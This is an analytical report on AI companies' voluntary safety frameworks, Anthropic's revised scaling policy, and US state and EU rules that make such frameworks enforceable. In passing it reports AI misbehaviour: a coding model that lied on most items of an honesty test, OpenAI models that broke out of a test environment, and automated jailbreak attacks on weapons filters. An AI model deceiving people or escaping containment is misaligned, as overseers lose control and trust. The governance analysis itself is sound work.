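Karnofsky describes a "grey zone" in which a company cannot make a good case either that a risk is low or that it is high. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, despite a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects companies to spend a long time in this zone, where most people would see a pause as a false alarm.

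Commitments with severe consequences can also distort a company's judgement of its own models. The next set of thresholds would have required protecting Claude's weights from state-backed hackers, and Karnofsky saw no way to do that in time without something like a pause. Declaring a threshold crossed could therefore have badly damaged Anthropic. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he does not think the company made unreasonable calls.

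A commenter on the post objected that Anthropic had relieved the pressure by removing the consequences, while the conflict between commercial success and safety would keep growing. Karnofsky replied that feeling such pressure doesn't mean a company's governance has failed. Later events give him some support. In November 2026 Anthropic declared its automated research threshold met, based on what it expected from future models. This would have been far more burdensome under the old rules, but the declaration now also obliges Anthropic to do far less. A company could ease the pressure and keep the consequences by letting someone else decide whether a threshold has been met. Anthropic's own policy says that third parties, rather than developers, should ideally decide which safety arguments are good enough.

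All this is a good reason not to promise particular safeguards for models nobody has built, but it doesn't justify saying nothing about the longer term. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that older industries improved their safety practices by learning from accidents. AI developers may not be able to do the same, because some harms could be irreversible and capabilities may jump before adequate safeguards exist.

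An uncertain company can instead say how uncertain it is. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leaders saw "a reasonable probability" of models that would likely cross the next thresholds within two years. A number in place of "reasonable" would let outsiders compare that forecast with others and score it later. Karnofsky also has a private document on when Anthropic should pause alone, which he may adapt for publication. He doubts he could turn it into a reliable rule, and he may well be right, but he could publish it as a set of non-binding considerations with rough probabilities. A company can also promise who will make a decision and what it will publish afterwards, long before it knows what the decision should be.

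### Calling a goal a goal

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, had a "rather negative" first reaction to version 3, mainly because dropping the promise to pause made it more likely that Anthropic would deploy models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after comparing the company's three options. Anthropic could keep the promise and actually pause, and so fall behind; keep the promise and use its escape clause later; or drop the promise, explain why, and add other measures. They preferred the last option because they thought admitting the constraints was better than keeping "commitments that won't be followed in practice".

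The escape clause matters to Williams and Freund's reasoning. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, but the second version of the policy also let Anthropic lower its protections if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already thought a real pause unlikely, so they saw less to lose than some other critics did. They also feared that a company relying on the clause would be tempted to claim it was adding little to the risk, even when it was adding a lot. Version 3 does not remove that temptation, since Anthropic can still justify going ahead by comparing itself with its rivals, though it must now do so publicly.

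Their approval is conditional. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reports, and say the net effect will depend on how Anthropic carries out the policy and how others react. They also argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation. Amodei did so in June 2026, when he called for binding rules modelled on those of the US Federal Aviation Administration.

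A weakness of the honesty argument is that a company is more likely to do something if it has promised to. Williams and Freund themselves say that the old commitment increased the damage to Anthropic's reputation if it deployed a model without adequate protections. Relabelling the commitment as a recommendation gives readers a more accurate picture of what Anthropic will do, but it also makes it easier for Anthropic to deploy without those protections.

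Karnofsky believes goals can still exert enough pressure. His best example is Anthropic's work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help. To stop jailbreaks from getting weapons-related help, the company built filters that screen users' requests and Claude's answers. Engineers had to fit the filters into working products and keep them cheap, while other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked. Many of these people had different managers and more pressing work. Karnofsky credits the policy with getting them to cooperate, because everyone knew the company had publicly declared the goal and its leaders backed it. By contrast, the security goals for more advanced models seemed so far out of reach that they created little urgency. He compares this to running a 5K, where he would run faster chasing his personal best than chasing the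 world record.

However, that success came under the old policy, when missing the standard could have stopped Anthropic from releasing or training models, so it can't show that a goal works as well without that threat. Karnofsky calls this "very much an open question", but thinks embarrassment, annoyed executives and poor performance reviews will be strong enough incentives. The first results are encouraging but modest. By 2 April 2026, less than six weeks after publishing its Roadmap, Anthropic had met two of its goals by launching its advanced security projects and completing an internal report on data retention. It met them so quickly that it may have been close to meeting them anyway.

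### What a scenario is for

Scenario planners have a separate reason not to treat statements about the distant future as promises, or even as predictions. They write scenarios to test whether a plan would hold up in several different futures. The British government's *AI Scenarios 2030* leaves out government action for this reason. Comparing such a document with the real 2030 would not show whether it had served its purpose.

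Gan's paper shows how such a test works. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed that the United States and China pause frontier development together from 2035 to 2040. Gan asks how long such a pause could last if either country might cheat, using a scenario whose numbers are expressly "not estimates". Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that secretly resumes work later can catch up faster, leaving the other less time to respond. In the main example, the agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs after 18.9 months. Halving those costs extends that period to 31.8 months, while a two-month delay in responding to cheating shortens it to 10.9. Because the inputs are not estimates, the 18.9-month figure should not be judged against events. The paper is useful because it shows that a five-year pause would need inexpensive monitoring and a fast response,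 and outsiders can check whether the planners add them.

This defence covers a scenario's description of the world, but not what its author plans to do. A government that uses a scenario to justify a policy can still say what it will do and by when. The choice of scenarios also needs scrutiny, because planners can make almost any plan look sound by testing it only against convenient futures. When Gan replaces the milder risks in the main example with the scenario's own risks, the agreement can't start until month 6.1 and fails after month 10.4.

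## The case that the division weakens accountability

Critics of Anthropic's approach mostly accept that the future is uncertain and that a company pausing alone may fall behind. But they worry that a company free to decide which of its statements are promises will keep only the easy promises and relabel the rest. In the pair of posts *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He credits Anthropic with dropping its old promise openly instead of quietly breaking it later, and he doesn't think the company should pause just because it once said it would. But he argues that people had relied on that promise and can now only trust the company's leaders to choose well.

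In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) uses the scholar Mark Bovens's three-part definition of accountability: outsiders can see what a body does, a competent forum can make it justify itself, and that forum can impose consequences. Rost compares six arrangements for governing AI and describes AI companies' voluntary commitments as the weakest in design. No outside forum can punish a breach of these commitments, so enforcement depends on embarrassment, which works only if readers can tell when a company has broken its word.

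### Two sets of grades

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Lily Stelling and five colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion range from 0% (no mention) to 100%. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

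The gap is widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The median score is 20%, but a company that combined the best existing practices would score 75%. Banks and nuclear operators have long had internal auditors, for example, yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. A company can appoint an auditor without predicting what future models will do, so uncertainty about those models doesn't excuse these scores. Uncertainty is a better excuse in risk analysis, where even the combined best practices would score only 39%, perhaps because nobody has developed good methods.

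The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. They gave their lowest marks for "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. No company got better than a D+ in this area, and six failed.

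| | SaferAI framework score | Institute: overall | Institute: safety frameworks | Institute: existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C | C+ | D+ |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C− | F |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C | D |
| xAI | 16% | F | D | F |

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable, and such an endorsement is a policy position more than a safety practice. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open models like its own, which outsiders can scrutinise and customers can fit with their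 own controls.

The two assessments also overlap. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its grades on safety frameworks, though its own reviewers did the grading.

A document's score is weak evidence of how a company behaves. Stelling and colleagues warn that their scores may be too low for a company that does good work but writes little about it, and too high for one that doesn't follow through on a well-written framework. They checked whether a framework contained a practice, not how good the practice was, so a company could score well for thresholds set too high to catch a dangerous model. They also scored firm wording above hedged wording, so a company that honestly turned a promise it couldn't keep into a goal would lose marks without changing its behaviour.

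Neither assessment isolates the effect of separating promises from goals. SaferAI graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which still contained the promise to pause. The institute's reviewers graded Anthropic after it adopted version 3. They criticised the change but still ranked its framework first.

### Measures that nobody has to meet

Critics first object that the hardest measures appear as recommendations for the whole industry. Mowshowitz argues that if Anthropic's recommendations describe what it would take to keep the risks low, then by its own account anything less from Anthropic is not enough. He would expect a company that believed this to try very hard to meet the recommendations itself, at least while it was ahead of its rivals.

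He also worries that nothing now requires Anthropic to remain able to pause, though it could have kept its earlier promise to budget for a pause no matter what its rivals did.

The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost", and one thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". Stelling and colleagues explain that this could happen because several companies measure their risks against what competitors do or what is already available. When one company lowers its standards, it also lowers the baseline for the others.

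Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied making a U-turn and said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Sam Bowman, also of Anthropic, conceded that the company had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be. In comments Mowshowitz quotes, he said that the new commitments still had "some heft" because they offered more verifiable transparency, involving third parties. That is a fair answer about reporting, but it doesn't justify dropping the less demanding measures.

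### Details left until the model is ready

A company that waits until a model is trained to decide what safeguards it needs makes that decision when the pressure to release is greatest, because it has paid for the training and has not yet earned anything from the model. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often promise to develop protections instead of specifying them in advance. The problem is worst for loss of human control, where the median score for protections was 6%. Google DeepMind, for instance, wrote that it was "actively researching approaches".

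xAI's first framework shows what can happen in the meantime. The company published a draft in February 2025 with specific capability thresholds, and in July it released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded them. The final framework came out in August without those thresholds. This doesn't prove that xAI removed them because of Grok 4, but the company had left its rules unfinished until after the release, so nobody could hold it to them.

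Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, replied to critics of version 3 that setting sensible, precise thresholds years in advance had proved "extremely hard". Stelling and colleagues agree that some delay may reflect reasonable uncertainty.

A company can say how much risk it will accept before it knows how to stay within that limit, and outsiders could then compare its later choices with the limit. One paper gives the example of a less than 1% chance each year of causing more than $500 million in economic damage. No company scored even 25% for defining such a limit in terms that outsiders could verify. Nobody can yet calculate such probabilities reliably for a new model, but it would at least be obvious when a company had raised a stated limit.

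### Conditions that only the company can judge

An if-then commitment is only as firm as the test for whether its condition has been met. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes three disputes recorded by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. In each, the company had complied under its own interpretation of its rule.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classified as High in cybersecurity. Critics said OpenAI's safety framework required models with this classification to have safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully, and OpenAI conceded in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet that standard. The company replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also act alone over long periods. OpenAI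 says it has no robust way to test for that ability.

The same month, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson said Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had run further safety tests. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, but outsiders could not check this.

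xAI had a numerical rule. It would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week after publishing the rule, it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and explained that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A number makes a condition easier to check, but the company could still decide which models it covered.

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy relies even more on judgement, because its central standard is a "strong argument" that risks are low. Mowshowitz found Anthropic's argument about sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 convincing, but he doubts that he and Anthropic will stop finding such arguments strong at the same point, and he trusts other companies less. He also acknowledges that choosing another judge is difficult, because a government that could veto releases could use that power to pressure companies on other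 matters.

Independent evaluators could settle some of these disputes, but none of the twelve companies in SaferAI's study promised to let them publish their findings without interference.

### Easy goals and absent authors

A company that sets its own goals and grades itself can choose goals it expects to meet. Anthropic's Roadmap includes "moving towards" a system for monitoring all its internal AI development by January 2027, a goal that a single step in that direction would arguably meet. Mowshowitz sees some good details in the Roadmap, but he thinks even Anthropic's ambitious plans for the arrival of automated AI research "don't seem ambitious" because they don't deal with the main danger, a rapid and uncontrolled gain in capability.

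Gallagher makes a similar complaint about a separate document that Anthropic published just before a California safety law took effect. The document sorts risks into tiers without attaching binding protections to them. She expects an auditor would find Anthropic in compliance because the document "was designed to be easy to pass".

Karnofsky answers that people work harder towards goals they can reach. Outsiders can partly test whether goals are too easy if the company states its confidence in advance, as Anthropic did for its red-teaming programme. Finishing one goal early proves little, but if Anthropic met nearly all the goals in which it had only "moderate confidence", it would have been setting easy goals or understating its confidence.

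The people who set distant goals may also have left by the time those goals fall due. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic publicly left their jobs in a single week in February 2026. Karnofsky's rewrite removed Anthropic's promise to pause, but he did not work at the company when it first made that promise.

Still, turnover doesn't explain that reversal well. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, points out that senior employees who drafted the original policy were still at the company and were almost certainly involved in changing it.

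A named office can remain responsible after its holder leaves, but of the twelve companies, only Anthropic describes a dedicated risk officer in detail. Google DeepMind's framework used to name three internal councils and now refers only to an "appropriate governance function", so an outsider with a question in 2030 won't know whom to ask.

### Why a promise can fail before anyone breaks it

In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why a government may announce a policy that it will later want to abandon. In one of their examples, a government that wants nobody to build on a flood plain announces that it will never pay for flood defences. But once people have built houses there, it will prefer to protect them. Builders can predict this, so the announcement doesn't stop them. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent, because the best plan to announce today is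 not the best one to carry out later, even if nothing unexpected happens.

Suppose Larkmoor, the invented AI company, promises never to release a model with inadequate safeguards. If people believe the promise, Larkmoor immediately gains 30 through easier recruitment and lighter regulation. There is a one-in-four chance that it will later build such a model, and it would then lose 60 by holding the model back. The expected loss from keeping the promise is therefore 60 ÷ 4 = 15, so Larkmoor can expect to come out 15 ahead.

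Then Larkmoor builds the model. It has already received the 30 for its promise. It would now lose 60 by holding the model back but only 20, in reputation, by releasing it, so it releases the model. Anyone who knew these figures could have predicted this when Larkmoor made the promise, and would have given the company nothing in return.

Outsiders rarely know the figures, so they may half-believe the promise and give Larkmoor 15 instead of 30. The table shows Larkmoor's expected payoff at different levels of belief.

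| | Fully believed | Half believed | Not believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkmoor would keep the promise | 15 | 0 | −15 |
| Larkmoor would break it when it became costly | 25 | 10 | −5 |

The promise-breaker does better in every column, so making the promise tells outsiders nothing about which kind of company Larkmoor is.

Anthropic seems to have benefited early from its promise. Habryka says its employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them like Odysseus to the mast. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that Anthropic had used the commitments to recruit staff, dismiss critics and make the case for voluntary rules when governments were more open to regulation. In replies that Mowshowitz quotes, Thomas agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment, and said that the company and its staff, himself included, had shown "pretty poor judgement" in making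 the commitments sound so ironclad. He rejected the point about regulation, saying the company had hoped that successful voluntary commitments would become law.

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", as Gallagher recalls. They reasoned that training a leading model costs so much that investors and suppliers of computing power won't tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns. In their view, even a company that starts out caring about safety must act like any other business to keep that support.

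The prediction was largely right about Anthropic's promise to pause but less accurate about the policy as a whole, since Anthropic kept its existing protections and added regular reports. The word "easily" is also an overstatement, because Anthropic discussed the change for more than a year and took heavy public criticism. The prediction also doesn't distinguish a promise that became inconvenient from one the company sincerely came to think harmful, because the company would drop both.

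Relabeling a moderately expensive promise as a goal can lead a company to drop a measure it would otherwise have carried out. Defenders can say that nothing is lost when the company would have broken the promise anyway, and that may be true of the most expensive promises. A reputational penalty of 20 won't make Larkmoor keep a promise that costs 60, but it will make it keep one that costs 15. If Larkmoor relabels both as goals, and the reputational penalty for missing a goal is only 5, it will abandon the cheaper measure too. Mowshowitz makes this point about Anthropic when he writes that public anger at broken commitments was the enforcement mechanism.

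Larkmoor itself would gain from a harsher penalty. If the penalty for breaking its word were 80 instead of 20, it would hold the dangerous model back, people would believe the promise from the start, and Larkmoor would be 15 better off. Writing a firmer promise can't create that penalty, but a law that fined Larkmoor for breaking its word could.

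## The case that legal duties matter more than the wording of promises

Defenders and critics of Anthropic's approach disagree about which statements a company should label as promises. A third view holds that the label hardly matters because a company can rewrite any voluntary text, and that accountability depends on whether someone outside the company can inspect its conduct and penalise it. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* quotes Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, who sees "robust legal liability, regulation" and an end to the race between developers as the only way to reduce AI's harms. According to Fortune (2026), even OpenAI argued in August 2026 that California's rules should go beyond reporting.

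Three American states and the European Union now have rules on safety frameworks. All deal with what a company does today, but they differ in how much they require it to write about models it has not yet built.

### What the American states require

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. These companies must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including how it sets capability thresholds, protects unreleased model weights and manages the risks of models it uses only internally. With each new model, the company must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results.

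A company can write rules for models far more capable than its current ones, since its thresholds "may include multiple-tiered thresholds", but it doesn't have to write such rules or estimate when it will build those models. If it does put an if-then commitment in its framework, the commitment becomes legally binding. Only the state's attorney general can sue the company for breaking it, and the penalty can reach $1 million per violation.

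SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a company manages it, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. On a plain reading, a company that sincerely aimed for a goal and missed it would not violate the ban, but one that advertised a goal it had already abandoned might.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies most of California's requirements. But it requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them, so a vague paragraph would be harder to defend in New York. Fines for repeat violations rise to $3 million. The act also creates an office that can write further rules and consider new reporting requirements. The office could perhaps use this power to ask for plans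 or forecasts about future models, though the act doesn't require it to.

Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits, which California and New York do not, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must follow a published framework from 1 January 2028 and hire an independent auditor every year from then, or from 90 days after they first qualify as large. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, reports whether the developer has substantially complied, and describes any material deviations and the reasons for them. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

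Unlike other outsiders, an auditor with access to test results could tell whether Larkmoor had hidden a model that crossed its laboratory threshold. But the auditor's main task is to check whether the company followed its rules, and those rules may be too weak. The profession also barely exists, and Illinois has given its auditors until 2028. In a critique of OpenAI's proposals for federal rules, the Institute for Security and Technology warns that the proposals depend on evaluation methods and a system of certified assessors that nobody has built, and it expects building them to take years.

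### A legal duty to forecast

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives them a way to show that they comply, although following it is not conclusive evidence. According to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), the Code had 29 signatories by February 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and full enforcement of the Act's duties was due to begin on 2 August.

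The Code requires signatories to say much more about the future than the state laws do. For each major risk, a signatory must normally define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached, and outline the protections it would need at each tier. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the signatory must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

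So the Code does make forecasting a duty, at least for companies that rely on it to show compliance. If Larkmoor's best model were in tier 1, the company might forecast a 70% chance of a tier 2 model by the end of 2028. An outsider who had that forecast and the definition of tier 2 could grade it.

Outsiders may never see the estimate, because the Code requires companies to give their unredacted frameworks to the European AI Office, which must keep them confidential under the AI Act. A company also doesn't breach the Code if its estimate proves wrong. The Code only requires it to make and justify one, and the preamble describes information about future developments as "subject to change". The estimate covers only the next tier, and each company defines its own tiers.

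The AI Office may not be equipped to grade these forecasts itself. In a statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting warned in 2025 that it was "nobody's job" at the office to follow the frontier of AI development. They wanted a dedicated foresight unit and 100 people working on AI safety.

Still, the Code fills some gaps in voluntary frameworks. In March 2025 Anthropic withdrew its promise to define the next safety level's evaluations in advance. Four months later the Code introduced a similar commitment for every signatory. Before releasing a model, a signatory must tell the AI Office which foreseeable conditions would invalidate its argument that the model is safe. The Code also forbids retaliation against outside evaluators who follow its conditions, and in all but exceptional cases a company can't delay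 publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Main duties apply from** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | Full enforcement from August 2026 |
| **Current models** | Publish and follow a framework; summarise risk assessments | Same, with more detail | Same as California | Assess risks and proceed only if they are acceptable |
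| **Future models** | Higher thresholds optional; no forecast | Same, but the regulator can add reporting duties | Same as California | At least one unreached tier, planned protections, estimated timing |
| **Outside check** | None required | None required | Yearly independent audit | Reports to the AI Office; access for outside evaluators |
| **Largest fine for breaking own framework** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Depends on the AI Act, not the Code |

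### Why a fine can shorten a framework

A penalty works only if it exceeds what a company would lose by keeping its promise. Larkmoor released its dangerous model because it would have lost 60 by holding the model back and only 20 by breaking its word. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company that SB 53 fully covers, so by itself it won't keep a valuable model off the market. The lawsuit and the publicity may hurt more. The law also makes violations harder to hide by protecting safety staff who report them to the attorney general.

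Larger fines would create a different problem, since each company decides what goes into the document it must obey. Suppose each promise in Larkmoor's legally binding framework brings it $200,000 worth of goodwill, and each broken promise costs it $1 million. Larkmoor then gains from including a promise only if the chance of breaking it is below 20%, because 20% of $1 million is $200,000. It would keep a promise to test every model before release, which has perhaps a 2% chance of failure. A promise to be secure against state-backed hackers by 2030 might have a 50% chance of failure, which makes the expected fine $500,000. Larkmoor would remove that promise even if it fully intended to try to meet it.

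If the fine rose to $10 million, the cut-off would fall to 2%, and even the testing promise would bring no net gain. A bigger fine gives Larkmoor more reason to keep its existing promises but also discourages it from making new ones. It would stop making distant promises first, because those are the hardest to be sure of keeping.

A company must cover ten topics, which limits how much it can leave out, but it can cover a topic with a sentence like "We will take appropriate measures", which is almost impossible to violate. Gallagher says this goes further than letting companies grade their own homework, because they also write the standards.

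A company can also put its ambitious statements in a second document. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties and a separate, voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher thought an auditor would pass the compliance framework too easily. Zhu found that the framework's promise to explain material updates within 30 days follows the Californian law almost word for word. The framework's changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has removed the first three from its website, so nobody can check the changelog against them. Anthropic is more open about its Responsible Scaling Policy and has published a marked-up comparison with every revision since version 2.2.

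Anthropic's most distant commitments are all in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy: the plans for automated research, the Roadmap goals and the promises to delay that depend on what rivals do. If only the separate compliance framework counts under SB 53, Anthropic can't be fined for failing to follow these commitments. A prosecutor might argue that the voluntary policy counts too, because the law defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and does not address companies that publish two. The law's ban on misleading statements could also apply to Anthropic's claims in either document.

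If Anthropic could be fined for missing any Roadmap goal, it would probably publish fewer and easier goals, and the public would know less about its plans. That is a reason to leave the long-range goals without fines, but the law then adds nothing to Anthropic's accountability for them, which still depends on embarrassment.

Lawmakers can avoid rewarding companies for saying less by specifying what a framework must contain, as the Code does when it requires a tier that has not yet been reached. They can also hold companies liable for harm regardless of what they promised. Duball reports that a class action against OpenAI over a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face alleges a violation of a computer fraud law. Such a claim doesn't depend on a safety framework, but it can be brought only after someone has been harmed, so it is poorly suited to harms that nobody could reverse or compensate.

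### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

The Midas Project has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The first accusation, in February 2026, concerned the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had called the wording of its own framework ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me" (Fortune, 2026). The Midas Project added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

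This dispute complicates the idea that legal duties matter more than wording. California requires a company to do what its framework states, so the wording determines the legal duty. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, similarly says that companies choose the rules, and "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through".

In May 2026 OpenAI, like Anthropic before it, published a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI says the document applies parts of its existing approach to "specific regulatory obligations". Its headings, such as "Systemic risk acceptance determination", use the vocabulary of the EU Code, and it includes risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

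The second accusation, in September, concerned those tiers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI had committed to assessing each new model in all four categories and placing it in a tier from one to three, with matching protections. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the safety reports for these models assigned a tier in any category. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations of the law during the year.

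OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had tested the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity. It said the newer document explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". OpenAI seems to regard that document as a description of what it already does. But if the document is the framework that SB 53 requires, OpenAI must comply with it as written. The Midas Project also objected that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, so the older tests could not replace the missing tier. Two months before Astra's release, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment.

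The promise was very easy to check, because a reader could open the safety report and look for a number from one to three. The consequences are much less clear, because the law doesn't explain how to count violations. If each release counts once, the maximum fine for the three models is $3 million. If each missing tier counts separately, it is $12 million (3 × 4). The Midas Project can't take the matter to court, since that decision belongs to the attorney general.

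The case also shows how EU and California rules can work together. The EU Code requires signatories to define risk tiers, though California never required OpenAI to have them. Once OpenAI had put its tiers in a framework it published for regulators, the Midas Project could argue that California's law made them enforceable.

### Undertakings without legal force

On 29 September 2026 six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an agreement with President Trump called the White House Accord. It is voluntary, like the commitments that companies made at the White House in 2023. Its four points cover internal controls, staff with the power to enforce them, outside audits, and a board committee to review progress. Duball describes it as a stopgap while Trump continues to oppose federal legislation. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and the White House announced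 no means of enforcing it.

The original text had no dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed to some in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to hold" a meeting of an independent board committee.

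These pledges are easier to grade than much of what the state laws require, because they name the companies, the actions and the dates. But they are undemanding. The board meeting is only a goal, the roadmap is a promise to announce plans later, and the accord sets no date for finishing an audit, so a company can hire an auditor on time and never complete one. Illinois, by contrast, specifies what the auditor must see and report, and when the public can read it. A company that wanted its accord pledges to carry legal weight could copy them into its Californian framework, where breaking them could lead to a fine.

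The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed in November 2026, sets no deadlines. The Next Web reported that the call promises outside testing only "where appropriate".

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, but none had become law, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* in the publication Transformer. Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

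## Whether companies have kept their dated promises

Separating near-term promises from distant goals helps outsiders only if companies keep the near-term ones. Their record so far is mixed. Anthropic has met most of the dated safety goals it has closed since February 2026, although several required little more than writing a document or starting a project. Companies have a weaker record on the broader pledges they made to governments and the public in 2023 and 2024.

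The older pledges were commitments, whereas Anthropic calls its dated statements goals. Comparing them gives some support to Karnofsky's view that a public goal can push a company to act. But the comparison is uneven, because Anthropic chose its own goals and gave itself less than a year to meet most of them.

### Anthropic's Roadmap, goal by goal

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is the easiest record to check because the company keeps the old versions. *Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026) preserves the wording and date of each goal the company has closed or changed, and the Roadmap page lists the changes (Anthropic, 2026). The dates match those Mowshowitz copied when the Roadmap was new.

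The company set eight goals in February, two in April and two in October. The table shows where the goals stood on 5 December 2026, according to a log whose latest entries are dated 19 October.

| Goal | Set | Original date | Changes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start one to three "moonshot" security projects | February | 1 April 2026 | None | Met by 2 April |
| Internal report on data retention | February | 1 April 2026 | None | Met on 29 March; no follow-on goal |
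| Policy proposals for governments | February | 1 July 2026 | None | Met in June |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution | February | 1 October 2026 | Reworded on 10 July | Partly met; retired on 19 October |
| Internal red-teaming as good as the bug bounties | February | 1 January 2027 | None | Met early, on 6 October |
| Fully automated investigation of attacks | February | 1 January 2027 | None | Open |
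| "Eyes on everything" monitoring | February | 1 January 2027 | None | Open |
| Security upgrades "across the board" | February | 1 July 2027 | Two areas added on 19 October | Open |
| Study of a highly secure research environment | April | 15 May 2026 | Postponed to 30 September | "Broadly achieved", without physical security |
| Prototype of provable inference | April | 30 September 2026 | Renamed in October | Met, by Anthropic's account |
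| Policy proposal on embedded evaluators | October | 15 December 2026 | None | Open |
| Policy framework on the pace of AI development | October | 15 January 2027 | None | Open |

The red-teaming goal is the most impressive success, because it depended on research that might have failed. Anthropic built an automated system to find jailbreaks and tried it on the filters that block help with biological weapons. The company tested the system on three generations of filters, using eight questions it had also given outsiders in its bug bounties. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

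The February goal also covered chemical weapons, but Anthropic has reported results only for biological ones. Anthropic also judged the contest itself. It plans to publish a longer account, which would let outsiders see how it compared the entries.

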